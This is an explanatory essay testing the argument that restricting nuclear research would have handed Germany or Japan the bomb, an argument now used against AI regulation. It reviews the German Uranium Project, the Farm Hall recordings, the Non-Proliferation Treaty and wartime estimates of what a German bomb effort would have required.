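# Would restricting nuclear weapons research have let Germany or Japan build the bomb first?

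## What is the argument, and what kinds of restriction could it mean?

The atomic bomb often comes up in disputes over whether a country should restrict its development of a dangerous technology. The United States, working with Britain and Canada, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War in a secret programme called the Manhattan Project, and dropped two of them on Japan in August 1945. Many of the programme's scientists were refugees from Nazi Europe who feared that Germany would have the weapon first. Opponents of restrictions argue that if the Americans and British had limited their own nuclear research, Germany or perhaps Japan would have built the bomb and won the war. They conclude that a country that restricts a dangerous technology at home lets its enemies develop it first. This is the restriction argument. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer's *How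 Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, has made the same case against AI safety regulation, with China in Germany's place.

American leaders made nearly this argument within days of Hiroshima. On 6 August 1945 President Harry Truman, in *Statement Announcing the Use of the Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima*, spoke of a "race of discovery against the Germans". In a radio address three days later, quoted in Time's *U.S. & The World*, he described the disaster that would have come to all civilizations "if they had found it first". The wartime Secretary of War, Henry Stimson (1947), wrote in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* that scientists in Germany had achieved fission in 1938, that American officials in 1941 and 1942 believed the Germans were ahead, and that it was vital that Germany not be the first to bring atomic weapons into battle. Both men named Germany as the competitor. Japan fits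 the argument less well, because the American programme grew out of fear of a German bomb, not a Japanese one.

### Five premises

The restriction argument is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had some past event gone differently, and nobody can check one of those directly. But it rests on five separate claims, and the wartime record bears on each:

1. The rival was trying to get the weapon.
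2. It could have succeeded in time to matter.
3. The restriction would have bound us but not the rival.
4. A rival's being first would have been disastrous.
5. Building the weapon ourselves would have prevented that disaster or offset it.

All five claims must be true for the argument to work. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. A defender can answer that a bomb in Hitler's hands would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified the expense. That is a strong answer, but it defends the Manhattan Project as insurance, which is a weaker claim than that Germany would have won.

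Whether officials' beliefs were reasonable is also a separate question from whether they were true. In a recollection quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said that without firm knowledge to the contrary, the Americans had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of their government and industry. That could have been a sensible rule in 1942 even if the assumption was wrong.

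Some of the wording in the premises depends on unstated numbers. "In time to matter" implies a deadline, which Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, put at June 1944, before the Allied landings in Normandy, or at the latest the end of that year. They also assume that Germany would have needed several bombs to change the course of the war. "Disastrous" also depends on the number of bombs. One bomb on London would have been a horror, but it is less obvious that it would have rescued a Germany that was losing on the ground.

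The claim that an American bomb would have prevented or offset the disaster gets the least scrutiny. The bomb could have helped by ending the war before a German weapon was ready, or by making Hitler afraid to use one, but it would not by itself have stopped Germany's work on its own. Germany surrendered about ten weeks before the first American test, so the finished American bomb cannot have kept Germany from getting one.

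### What it takes to build a bomb

Whether a rival could have succeeded in time depends partly on physics. Uranium comes in two main forms, or isotopes. Uranium-238 makes up more than 99% of the natural metal and uranium-235 only 0.7%. When a neutron, one of the particles in the core of an atom, strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split in two, a process called fission. This releases a great deal of energy and two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor keeps the reaction steady by having one neutron from each fission cause exactly one more. In a bomb, the number of fissions grows at every step, and the reaction ends in about a millionth of a second.

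A bomb needs fissile material, meaning material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium cannot, because its uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons. There are two ways to get fissile material.

The uranium route is enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them by a weight difference of little more than 1%, repeating the process many times. One American plant pumped uranium gas through 2,892 tanks fitted with metal membranes, whose fine holes let the lighter molecules through slightly more often.

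The plutonium route starts with a reactor. A moderator, in practice graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen), slows the neutrons so that even natural uranium can sustain a steady chain reaction. The uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons and changes over several days into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the used fuel, although the fuel is so radioactive that they must work behind heavy shielding.

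Making enough material for a bomb by either route takes industrial plants. Popp and colleagues, drawing on Manhattan Project figures, give the yield of a natural-uranium reactor as about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6.3 kilograms, so a one-megawatt reactor would have taken some 23 years to make that much. The three reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, ran at 250 megawatts each and could together make it in eleven days. Hanford cost about $390 million to the end of 1945, and its construction camp housed 45,000 people in July 1944. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion and by the end of the war were using close to 1% of the electricity generated in the United States. By mid-August 1945 they had produced roughly 70 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb. In his statement of 6 August, Truman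 emphasized that the United States had money and industry to spare and that its plants were beyond the reach of enemy bombers.

### Four kinds of restriction

"Restriction" can mean at least four policies, and the bomb supplies an example of each.

- Self-restraint: a state limits or forgoes its own development, whatever its rivals do. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons programme before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, as the US Department of Energy (2021) records.
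- Secrecy: a state withholds scientific results so that rivals cannot use them. In May 1945 most of the officials advising Truman's government on the bomb wanted to protect the American monopoly for the time being, though, by the account in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they conceded that the secrets would not keep for long.
- Denial: a state keeps materials, equipment or facilities out of a rival's hands by purchase, export control, sabotage or bombing. Norwegian commandos wrecked the heavy-water section of the Vemork plant on 28 February 1943, which cost the Germans 500 kilograms of the moderator they had chosen.
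- Mutual agreement: rivals accept the same limit, usually with inspection to check compliance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known nuclear agreement, although its limits are not the same for everyone.

The argument assumes that the restriction binds us but not the rival, which is true of self-restraint by definition. Had Roosevelt simply declined to build a bomb, that decision would not have slowed Germany, so the argument is strongest here. Secrecy lets work at home continue while cutting off the rival's access to it. Scientists who cannot read one another's results do repeat one another's mistakes, but it would be odd to say that keeping results from Germany would have helped Germany win. Denial reverses the premise, since it leaves the rival with less. A mutual agreement restrains both sides if both comply, so the dispute is over whether a rival could cheat in secret, how quickly,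 and whether anyone would notice. A person who cites the bomb against restriction in general has therefore usually made a case only against self-restraint.

No agreement with inspections was available during the war. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that it took more than a decade after 1945 to build the first international nuclear authority. The closest thing to a wartime proposal is disputed. In September 1941 Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's wartime fission research, the Uranium Project, visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. *New Insights?* (2002), an essay from the Munich physics institute named after Heisenberg and therefore a sympathetic source, discusses the visit alongside the question of whether the small community of nuclear physicists could agree not to work on bombs. The physicist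 Victor Weisskopf reported hearing from Bohr that Heisenberg had wanted to propose something like this, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, but Bohr suspected dishonesty or manipulation by the Nazi government. Even if Heisenberg was sincere, this would have been a promise between scientists, which neither side's government had made and nobody could have checked.

After the war the choice between kinds of restriction became explicit. In September 1945, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson argued that the bomb was too revolutionary to be handled through the old custom of secrecy and military superiority, and he urged a direct approach to the Soviet Union about control. Less than two years later he defended the wartime race in print. The two positions are consistent, because he rejected self-restraint against Hitler but favoured trying for agreement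 with Moscow.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) comes up frequently in these arguments, and *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026) notes that people who want international rules for AI often look to it for ideas. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. The full text, in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from UNODA, the UN disarmament office, has eleven articles, a few of which matter most.

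Article IX defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. China first tested a little over two years before that date. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. It has stayed out, as have Israel and Pakistan. The five nuclear-weapon states promise under Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise under Article II not to make or acquire them.

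Article III places inspection almost entirely on the states that renounce nuclear weapons. They must accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Inspectors compare what a government has declared with what they find on visits and with other information, to detect material missing from civilian use. By May 2023 the agency had such comprehensive agreements with 182 states, according to IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have no comparable obligation. As the Arms Control Association explains, they have volunteered selected civilian sites for inspection, and they can take material out again. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's finding for that year that material in those sites had stayed in peaceful use or had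 left inspection under the terms of the agreements. Article III also involves denial, because no member may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under inspection.

In return, Article IV recognises the renouncing states' right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Article VI sets no timetable, as the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT after New York* points out, and all five nuclear-weapon states are now modernising their arsenals. The treaty does not exactly license the five to keep their bombs, but it leaves them with the bombs while obliging them to negotiate. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

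A member can also leave under Article X, on three months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, the lawmakers invoke that article and complain of "structural discrimination". Iran was still a member in November 2026, when the clerical body that chooses its Supreme Leader asked the authorities to study withdrawal, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reported.

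A rule like the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds countries that don't yet have the bomb and does not stop the one already in the lead, so the claim that it would have handed the bomb to Hitler gets the treaty's design backwards. If the cut-off had been just after the first American test in July 1945, the United States would have kept its bombs, but it would have given up the freedom to share them with allies and accepted a duty to negotiate on disarmament. Every other country would have renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections.

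If the cut-off had been 1940, before anyone had a bomb, there would have been no privileged group. The rule would have been a ban on all sides, with inspectors in Berlin and Tokyo. No government at war would have accepted that, and Article X would have let any of them withdraw.

The same design is a problem for the treaty's admirers, because if Germany had tested first, a cut-off after that test would have protected the German bomb and forbidden the Allied one. The value of a rule that freezes a lead depends on which state is ahead, so the order of events matters. The start of the German programme is dated to either April 1939, when a first research group formed, or September 1939, when the army's project followed.

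| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
| April 1939 | Germany's first uranium research group forms |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter warning Roosevelt of a possible German bomb |
| September 1939 | War begins in Europe; the German army starts the Uranium Project |
| Spring 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, show in a short memorandum that a bomb is feasible |
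| October 1941 | Roosevelt approves the American atomic programme |
| June 1942 | German leaders decide against an industrial bomb effort; modest reactor research goes on |
| August 1942 | The Manhattan Project formally begins |
| December 1942 | A reactor in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| February 1943 | Norwegian commandos sabotage the Vemork heavy-water plant |
| September 1944 | The first Hanford reactor starts up |
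| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb in New Mexico |
| August 1945 | American bombs destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Japan surrenders |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |

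## How far did Germany get?

German scientists approached their government about uranium twice within four months of the discovery of fission. In April 1939 two Göttingen physicists, Georg Joos and Wilhelm Hanle, wrote to the education ministry about the new source of energy. The letter reached Abraham Esau, head of physics at the Reich Research Council, which oversaw civilian research. Esau called a meeting in Berlin in the last week of April, which founded the first Uranium Club and led to a ban on uranium exports. He did not know that the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck had written to the War Office that month about the possibility of very powerful explosives. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, quote Harteck's later explanation that "there was no support for scientific research in those days". So the first German approach to the army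 about a bomb was at least partly a request for money.

Army Ordnance, the office that developed the army's weapons, took over uranium research around the outbreak of war in September 1939. According to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), it ordered Esau's group to stop work and seized the uranium oxide he had collected. Kurt Diebner, an army physicist, ran the new project and called leading nuclear physicists to a meeting in Berlin on 16 September.

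Werner Heisenberg joined within days and supplied the theory in December. He correctly identified heavy water and very pure carbon as suitable moderators. He was also right that an explosive would need almost pure uranium-235, but for the wrong reason. He thought uranium-238 would spoil a bomb by absorbing neutrons as they slowed down. In a real bomb the neutrons stay fast, because the explosion is over too quickly for anything to slow them. He was picturing a bomb as a runaway reactor, which would melt long before it could explode like a bomb.

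In the summer of 1940 Heisenberg's younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker realised that a bomb could be made by the plutonium route, though he identified the wrong element until an American paper pointed to element 94, as plutonium was then known. The historian Mark Walker notes in PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* that Weizsäcker applied for a patent on the process in 1941. Nobody in Germany followed up the idea in the laboratory. Making even a trace of plutonium required a cyclotron, a machine that speeds up atomic particles, and Germany's first sizeable one did not run until the autumn of 1944.

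The project stayed small throughout the war. By Popp and de Klerk's count, fewer than a hundred people worked on it, scattered over 22 institutes in 12 cities, and about three-quarters of the work was basic science. It cost about 10 million marks, which Popp and de Klerk convert to 2 million dollars, a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's 2 billion. At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar that Popp and colleagues give, it would be 4 million dollars, or one five-hundredth. The V-2 rocket cost about 2 billion marks, two hundred times as much as the uranium work, so the German state could fund a new weapon on that scale when it wanted one.

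### The decisions of 1942

The army lost patience with the project when the war turned against Germany. On 5 December 1941, with German forces bogged down outside Moscow, Erich Schumann, head of research at Army Ordnance, warned the institute directors that he could justify the work only if it was certain to have an application in the foreseeable future. By then the army wanted results within about nine months. A conference on 16 December decided to cut the army's funding heavily and return the project to the Reich Research Council, though Diebner's group continued its own experiments at Gottow, an army site near Berlin.

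Army Ordnance summed up its scientists' work in a long report for a conference held on 26 to 28 February 1942. The introduction and conclusion present element 94 as a promising explosive. The technical results between them run to more than a hundred pages and draw on some 140 secret papers, but Popp and colleagues found no experiments on element 94 there and no work on how a bomb would explode. The technical chapters cover the fission of uranium-235 by slow neutrons and of uranium-238 by fast ones, but not the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which is how a uranium bomb works. The introduction therefore makes Germany seem much further along than it was.

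Heisenberg lectured to senior research officials on the first day of the conference. The text, available in English in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy 1995), is good evidence that he understood the basics of how to obtain material for a bomb. The lecture was also a kind of sales pitch. The education ministry, which sponsored the lectures, was taking over the research from the military, and Heisenberg later said the first large funds came that spring, after the scientists had convinced the education minister, Bernhard Rust.

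The project also had its first real experimental success that spring. In Leipzig, Heisenberg and the physicist Robert Döpel built an experimental reactor named L-IV. It was an aluminium sphere about 80 centimetres across, filled with layers of uranium powder and heavy water, with a radioactive neutron source at the centre. They measured about 1% more neutrons reaching the surface than the source supplied, which meant that fission in the uranium was adding neutrons. They concluded that a bigger version, with about ten tons of solid uranium and five of heavy water, would sustain a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago also got a positive result at about the same time.

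Heisenberg then met Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, on 4 June 1942 (Reed gives 6 June). Several senior officers attended, including General Emil Leeb, the head of Army Ordnance. Heisenberg described the military uses of fission but advised that Germany could not produce a bomb, because nobody there could enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer offered to build cyclotrons at least as big as the American ones, but Heisenberg declined, saying the Germans lacked experience. Speer approved some building work, including a bunker in Berlin for a large reactor. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), an account sympathetic to Heisenberg, describes him as very happy with this outcome, because it spared him from choosing between working on a bomb and risking his life by refusing. On 23 June a hydrogen explosion destroyed L-IV, and Heisenberg and Döpel barely escaped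 injury.

In the detailed histories, officials below Hitler made the key decisions about the project. Schumann proposed that the army withdraw, Leeb readily agreed, and Speer, after hearing the scientists, did not ask for an industrial effort. Hitler's part was indirect. He ordered more efficient arms production in late 1941, and that order led to the army's review. Popp and de Klerk think the project would have differed in character and size had Hitler demanded a bomb, which implies that he never did. Many other accounts nevertheless say that Hitler stopped the project. DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* (2023), for example, quotes the historian Takuma Melber as saying that Hitler "had difficulties understanding the project" and cut its support in 1942.

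In 1942 Army Ordnance and Speer declined to start a bomb programme on an industrial scale, but reactor research continued, so it is misleading to say that Germany cancelled a bomb programme that year.

### The last reactors

For the next three years two groups competed for the same uranium and heavy water. Heisenberg's group in Berlin stacked uranium in flat plates, partly because plates made the calculations easier. Diebner's group at Gottow hung small uranium cubes in heavy water. The cubes worked better, since neutrons escape more easily from a small lump into the heavy water. One of Diebner's piles gave off 6% more neutrons than its source supplied. Heisenberg still used plates again when the Berlin bunker was ready in the spring of 1944.

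Heisenberg also wrongly believed that a reactor would steady itself at about 800°C, so the German piles had no control rods. This mistake could have killed him, and neither group corrected it during the war.

As the Soviet army approached, the Berlin group moved its materials to Haigerloch, a village in south-west Germany, and built its last pile, B-VIII, in a former wine cellar. This time the physicists used Diebner's design, with 664 uranium cubes hung on wires in 1.5 tons of heavy water. Their only emergency control was a block of neutron-absorbing cadmium that they could throw into the pile. The neutron count rose as they pumped in the heavy water, but the chain reaction never became self-sustaining. They estimated that the pile needed to be 50% larger.

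Physicists measure the shortfall with the reproduction factor *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, which is 1 in a steady reactor. Italian engineers who simulated B-VIII in 2009 got a *k* of about 0.85, according to Reed. At that value, each generation of neutrons was 15% smaller than the one before, so a single starting neutron led to a total of only about seven, or 1/(1 − 0.85), before the chain died out. The cubes hung 5 to 8 centimetres apart, but neutrons need about 11 centimetres of heavy water to slow down fully.

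American troops captured Haigerloch on 23 April 1945. Fermi's reactor had sustained a chain reaction in December 1942, so Germany ended the war more than two years behind in achieving one. Even if the German pile in the Haigerloch cellar had sustained a chain reaction, it would not have produced a useful amount of plutonium, because it had no means of removing the heat that production on that scale would generate.

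### Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house with microphones hidden in its walls. The group included Heisenberg, Weizsäcker, Harteck, Diebner and Otto Hahn. On the evening of 6 August they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima. "I don't believe a word of the whole thing," Heisenberg said, according to the extracts published by German History in Documents and Images as *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*.

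Heisenberg's technical remarks are more revealing than his disbelief. He doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235, though a bomb took only tens of kilograms. Hahn objected that Heisenberg had once told him very little was needed. A little over a week later, Heisenberg gave the others a better but still inaccurate calculation.

Popp and de Klerk conclude from his first attempt that Heisenberg had never before calculated the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), blames much of the confusion on the scarcity of news and on the men's desperate wish to believe that nobody had outdone them. Hahn's objection gives Walker's view some support. But the gap in the February 1942 report is hard to explain if Heisenberg had understood a bomb properly, and he would probably not have talked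 about tons if he had done the calculation carefully. His improvement within about a week suggests that he was able to work out the physics but hadn't tried very hard to during the war. He knew which materials would make a bomb but had only a poor idea of how one would work.

The scientists also talked about their motives. Weizsäcker said that the physicists had not built a bomb because they had not wanted to, "on principle". Hahn answered that he did not believe it. Erich Bagge told Diebner privately that the claim was absurd, since it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Bagge also recalled a meeting in September 1939 at which two senior physicists, Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger, had declared that it "must be done". Heisenberg said that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be working on a reactor and not a bomb. He also said that in the spring of 1942 they would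 not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men.

That last remark could express a scruple, but it sounds more like fear of promising the Nazi government something enormous and failing to deliver. Bagge said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks without success, the physicists would have been beheaded. The recordings are strong evidence of what the men knew, because such shock is hard to fake, but much weaker evidence of why they had acted as they did. By the next day Weizsäcker was predicting that history would credit the Germans with a peaceful engine and the Allies with a "ghastly weapon of war".

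### Did the Germans try?

Hardly any historians now think Germany was close to a bomb. Historians disagree about why it wasn't, as Reed (2025) points out in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book.

Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who was scientific head of Alsos, the Allied mission that investigated German nuclear work, gave the first answer in 1947. He found no meaningful weapons programme, and he blamed Nazi interference in science and Heisenberg's own mistakes. In the 1950s the journalist Robert Jungk replied, largely from interviews with the participants, that the German scientists had held back on moral grounds. Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg had deliberately steered the project away from a bomb. Max Perutz, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books* ("War on Heisenberg"), found the documentary case against Goudsmit persuasive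 and added that Goudsmit had later apologised to Heisenberg. Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg had misunderstood the physics of the bomb and that the story of moral reluctance was a cover for that error.

Walker has worked on the question the longest. He studied the roughly 400 secret German reports that Alsos collected, which Jungk had been unable to use, and first published his account in 1989. He argues that the scientists worked as hard as they could with the people and materials they had, and did not slow the work or resist Hitler by withholding a weapon. The state, however, never made the industrial effort that a bomb required. Walker wrote in 2024 that whether the Germans tried "depends on the meaning of 'try'". In his shorter essay for PBS, he is a little more critical of the scientists, saying they did not push as hard as they could have. He calls them neither heroes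 nor villains.

Popp and de Klerk argue that the scientists did not do their best. Their strongest example is an experiment that Harteck planned in the spring of 1940. Harteck borrowed 15 tons of dry ice to use as a moderator and asked for all the uranium available. Diebner and Heisenberg sent 185 kilograms. A recent calculation puts the requirement at 12 to 20 tons of uranium oxide. Heisenberg admitted after the war that he had opposed the experiment because he disliked Harteck's plan to "do the whole project at once". The scientists also refused Speer's cyclotrons and did no work on plutonium, so it is difficult to maintain that they pursued every opening.

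Popp and de Klerk's explanation is less convincing. They count a dozen such oddities, observe that all of them delayed the project, and infer that there "must have been a strategy" to avoid arousing political interest in a bomb. But a small project that its own sponsors did not value would also have been slow in every respect, and Schumann used to call the work "atomic nonsense". Karl Wirtz, who worked under Heisenberg, blamed weak management and the rivalry between Heisenberg and Diebner. Heisenberg's lecture of February 1942 also fits badly with a plan to keep politicians uninterested. Popp and de Klerk concede that they cannot prove their interpretation, because no internal papers of Army Ordnance survive. In their 2026 article with Reed, they are more careful and treat the physicists' motives as speculation. They also no longer count the rejection of graphite as a moderator among the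 oddities, because they now think it was correct.

The main exception to this picture comes from the last months of the war. Rainer Karlsch argued in *Hitlers Bombe* (2005) that a group of German scientists had tested a nuclear device. In his PBS essay, Walker accepts that a small team under Diebner built and tested something, apparently a hollow shell of high explosive meant to set off fission and fusion together. Nobody knows whether a nuclear reaction took place, and at best the device would have been far weaker than the bombs dropped on Japan. Popp and colleagues dismiss bombs of this type as impossible. If the test did happen, a few people in Germany were trying to make some kind of nuclear weapon in 1945, but their effort was much smaller than a national programme.

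Germany built no production plant, which shows that the state made no serious attempt to build a bomb. Walker and his critics agree on this. The surviving technical reports show that the scientists had no usable bomb design. The scientists' motives will probably remain in dispute, because the evidence for them consists mostly of recollections by men with reputations to protect.

Motives matter less for the first premise of the restriction argument, that the rival was trying to get the weapon. From 1939 to 1941 the German army paid scientists to find out whether fission had military uses, including a bomb, so Germany was trying only in a weak sense. The argument works only if the rival is making the industrial effort a bomb requires. Germany never made that effort, so the premise is false for Germany in the sense that matters. American restraint would probably not have made it true, because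 Schumann, Leeb and Speer acted on Germany's own military situation and their scientists' advice, and there is no sign that they knew how large the American effort was becoming.

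## Could Germany have built a bomb if it had tried?

Germany never made the industrial effort to build a bomb, but a defender of the restriction argument can reply that it might have. The danger then depends on whether a German crash programme could have succeeded before the war ended. Popp and colleagues concluded in a February 2026 article that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach, but that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible if an aggressive, coordinated project had started by about mid-1940.

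One study estimates how much of the American effort Germany could have copied, using costs, labour and timetables from two real programmes, the Manhattan Project and the V-2 rocket. Both formally began in mid-1942. At 2.5 marks to the dollar, the V-2 cost 40% as much as the Manhattan Project, in an economy about 44% as large as the American one. The two programmes were therefore about equally heavy burdens on their economies, and the V-2 is a fair guide to what Germany could have borne.

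Popp and colleagues take the 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers who worked on the V-2, a third of whom died, as an upper limit on the labour available for a German bomb project. The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at about 125,000. Popp and colleagues suppose that prisoners would also have had to build the reactors and handle the radioactive waste, without adequate protection.

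Time was the tightest constraint. The Manhattan Project took about three years from August 1942 to produce four bombs, but British and American scientists had already spent three years on the groundwork. Popp and colleagues give Germany four years for both the groundwork and the production, from June 1940, when an American paper suggested a route to plutonium, to the Normandy landings in June 1944.

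### The uranium route

Popp and colleagues put the cost of the Oak Ridge uranium plants at three times that of the V-2, but at their own exchange rate it was only one and a half times. Electricity would not have ruled the project out either, since Oak Ridge at its peak used power at a rate of roughly 2.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 3% of what Germany generated in 1943. Building similar plants would have been a terrible burden for Germany, but these figures alone do not show that it was impossible.

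The technical record is more convincing. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth first tried to enrich uranium in thermal diffusion tubes, a German invention of 1938 that separates isotopes with a temperature difference. The tubes worked much less well than expected with uranium hexafluoride, the only practical uranium gas, and they gave up on them in autumn 1941. The Americans later used the same method only for a small first step, from 0.7% to 0.86% uranium-235. Harteck and Groth turned next to centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning the gas, but shortages and air raids slowed them. The American physicist Jesse Beams, whose design they had borrowed, studied their work after the war and judged that in 1945 they were far behind where the Americans had been when they dropped their own centrifuges at the end of 1943.

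That left the methods the Americans used on a large scale, which were slow even for them. One Oak Ridge plant needed over 12,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for its magnet coils. Another received its first uranium gas only in January 1945. Even with these plants, the United States had enough enriched uranium for only one bomb in August 1945. Germany would have had to do better with a smaller economy and under bombardment, so the finding on uranium seems secure.

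### The plutonium route

Plutonium was much cheaper. Hanford and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, together cost the equivalent of about 1.2 billion marks, a little under 60% of what the V-2 cost. An earlier estimate by Popp and de Klerk, about 100 million marks for the first bombs, is far too low. They seem to have spread the cost of Hanford over the 36 bombs a year that the plant could make, but a country has to pay for the whole plant before it gets its first bomb.

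At 0.75 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt, a 100-megawatt reactor would make 75 grams a day and need 80 days to make 6 kilograms, about one bomb's worth. Cooling the fuel and extracting the plutonium would take more time. The table applies the same rate to real reactors of the 1940s. The power figures come from Popp and colleagues, Reed's survey of wartime reactors and Waltham's *An Early History of Heavy Water* (1998).

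| Reactor | Moderator | Power | Plutonium per day | Time to make 6 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-3, near Chicago, 1944 | Heavy water | 0.3 MW | 0.2 g | 73 years |
| X-10, Oak Ridge, 1943 | Graphite | 4 MW | 3 g | 5½ years |
| NRX, Canada, 1947 | Heavy water | 10 MW (design) | 7.5 g | 2 years 2 months |
| Hypothetical German reactor | Heavy water | 100 MW | 75 g | 80 days |
| One Hanford reactor, 1944 | Graphite | 250 MW | 190 g | 32 days |

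A bomb programme needed a reactor several hundred times as powerful as CP-3, the first heavy-water reactor anywhere. Canada, with American help, finished designing its 10-megawatt heavy-water reactor in July 1944 and did not start it until July 1947. The project became less urgent when the war ended, but it still suggests that 100 megawatts from heavy water by 1943 was a very ambitious target.

Some wartime fears were also exaggerated. According to Popp and de Klerk, the physicist Eugene Wigner warned that Germany might build a 100-megawatt reactor and finish six bombs before the end of 1942. Such a reactor would have needed 480 days to produce the material for six bombs, so it would have had to be at full power by early September 1941. But German physicists did not measure any increase in neutrons until spring 1942.

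Germany made about 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal in the whole war, far too little to produce plutonium in a graphite reactor like X-10, which held about 100,000 kilograms. A heavy-water reactor needs much less uranium. CP-3, which used heavy water, ran on about 2,500 kilograms, and Germany could have supplied that several times over.

But a production reactor keeps consuming fresh uranium. Each Hanford reactor held 250 tons and irradiated it for about 100 days. At 0.75 grams per megawatt-day, each ton yielded about 75 grams of plutonium, so the 6 kilograms in one bomb took about 80 tons of uranium. Germany's entire wartime output of uranium metal, treated the same way, would have yielded about one kilogram. Longer irradiation yields more plutonium per ton, but also more of an unwanted isotope, plutonium-240.

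For the small reactors that Germany was trying to build, heavy water was the tighter limit. CP-3 held about 6,300 kilograms. The Norwegian plant was the world's only large producer when Germany seized it in 1940. It made 10 kilograms a month at first and later at most 180. Even at that rate, filling a reactor like CP-3 would have taken 35 months. Waltham puts the actual output after the takeover at about one ton a year, but German physicists thought they needed four to five tons for one reactor.

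### From plutonium to a weapon

Germany's first obstacle would have been the lack of a cyclotron to make trial samples of plutonium. In 1939, 14 cyclotrons were running in the world, nine of them in the United States, where chemists had made 0.3 micrograms of plutonium-239 by March 1941. Germany had only a very small accelerator in Bonn. After its conquests it could have used the cyclotrons in Copenhagen and Paris, but Heisenberg blocked a plan to move the Copenhagen machine to Germany, and the physicist Wolfgang Gentner, whom the Germans had put in charge of the one in Paris, kept the Uranium Club away from it.

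Extracting plutonium in bulk would have endangered the workers, and an Allied bomb hitting the plant could have contaminated a whole region, so Popp and colleagues think the work would have had to be done in rock caverns. This was conceivable, since Germany built the V-2 in tunnels, but it would have made the project slower and more expensive.

Plutonium metal is hard to work with because its crystal structure changes several times as it heats up, and the Los Alamos metallurgists had to find an alloy with gallium before they could shape it reliably. Plutonium-240 was a worse problem because its nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons, which can set off the bomb too early and waste it. The remedy was implosion, in which explosives all around a ball of plutonium squeeze it inwards very fast. All the detonators must fire within about a microsecond of one another, and Popp and colleagues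 call this the hardest problem solved at Los Alamos, where the staff peaked at about 2,500. Germany had one advantage here, because its army had worked for years on shaped charges, which are explosives that concentrate a blast.

Germany also had no counterpart to Frisch and Peierls's memorandum on why a bomb was feasible. Heisenberg's description of a nuclear explosive took up about half a page of a 42-page report on reactors. Popp and colleagues regard the lack of such a memorandum as the most important obstacle, because without one officials had no basis for committing the money a bomb would require. It was also the easiest obstacle to remove, since Frisch and Peierls apparently wrote theirs in a few days and several German physicists could have done the same.

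### How good is the study?

Much of the study depends on hindsight. This helps the hypothetical German project by letting it choose plutonium at once, although a sensible planner in 1940 could not have known that thermal diffusion would disappoint or that implosion would work. The Americans did not know either, so they funded several methods at the same time. Hindsight also hurts the project by imposing a deadline based on the Allied landing in France in June 1944, which nobody in Berlin expected in the summer of 1940. Germany had just beaten France and seemed to have no need of a new weapon.

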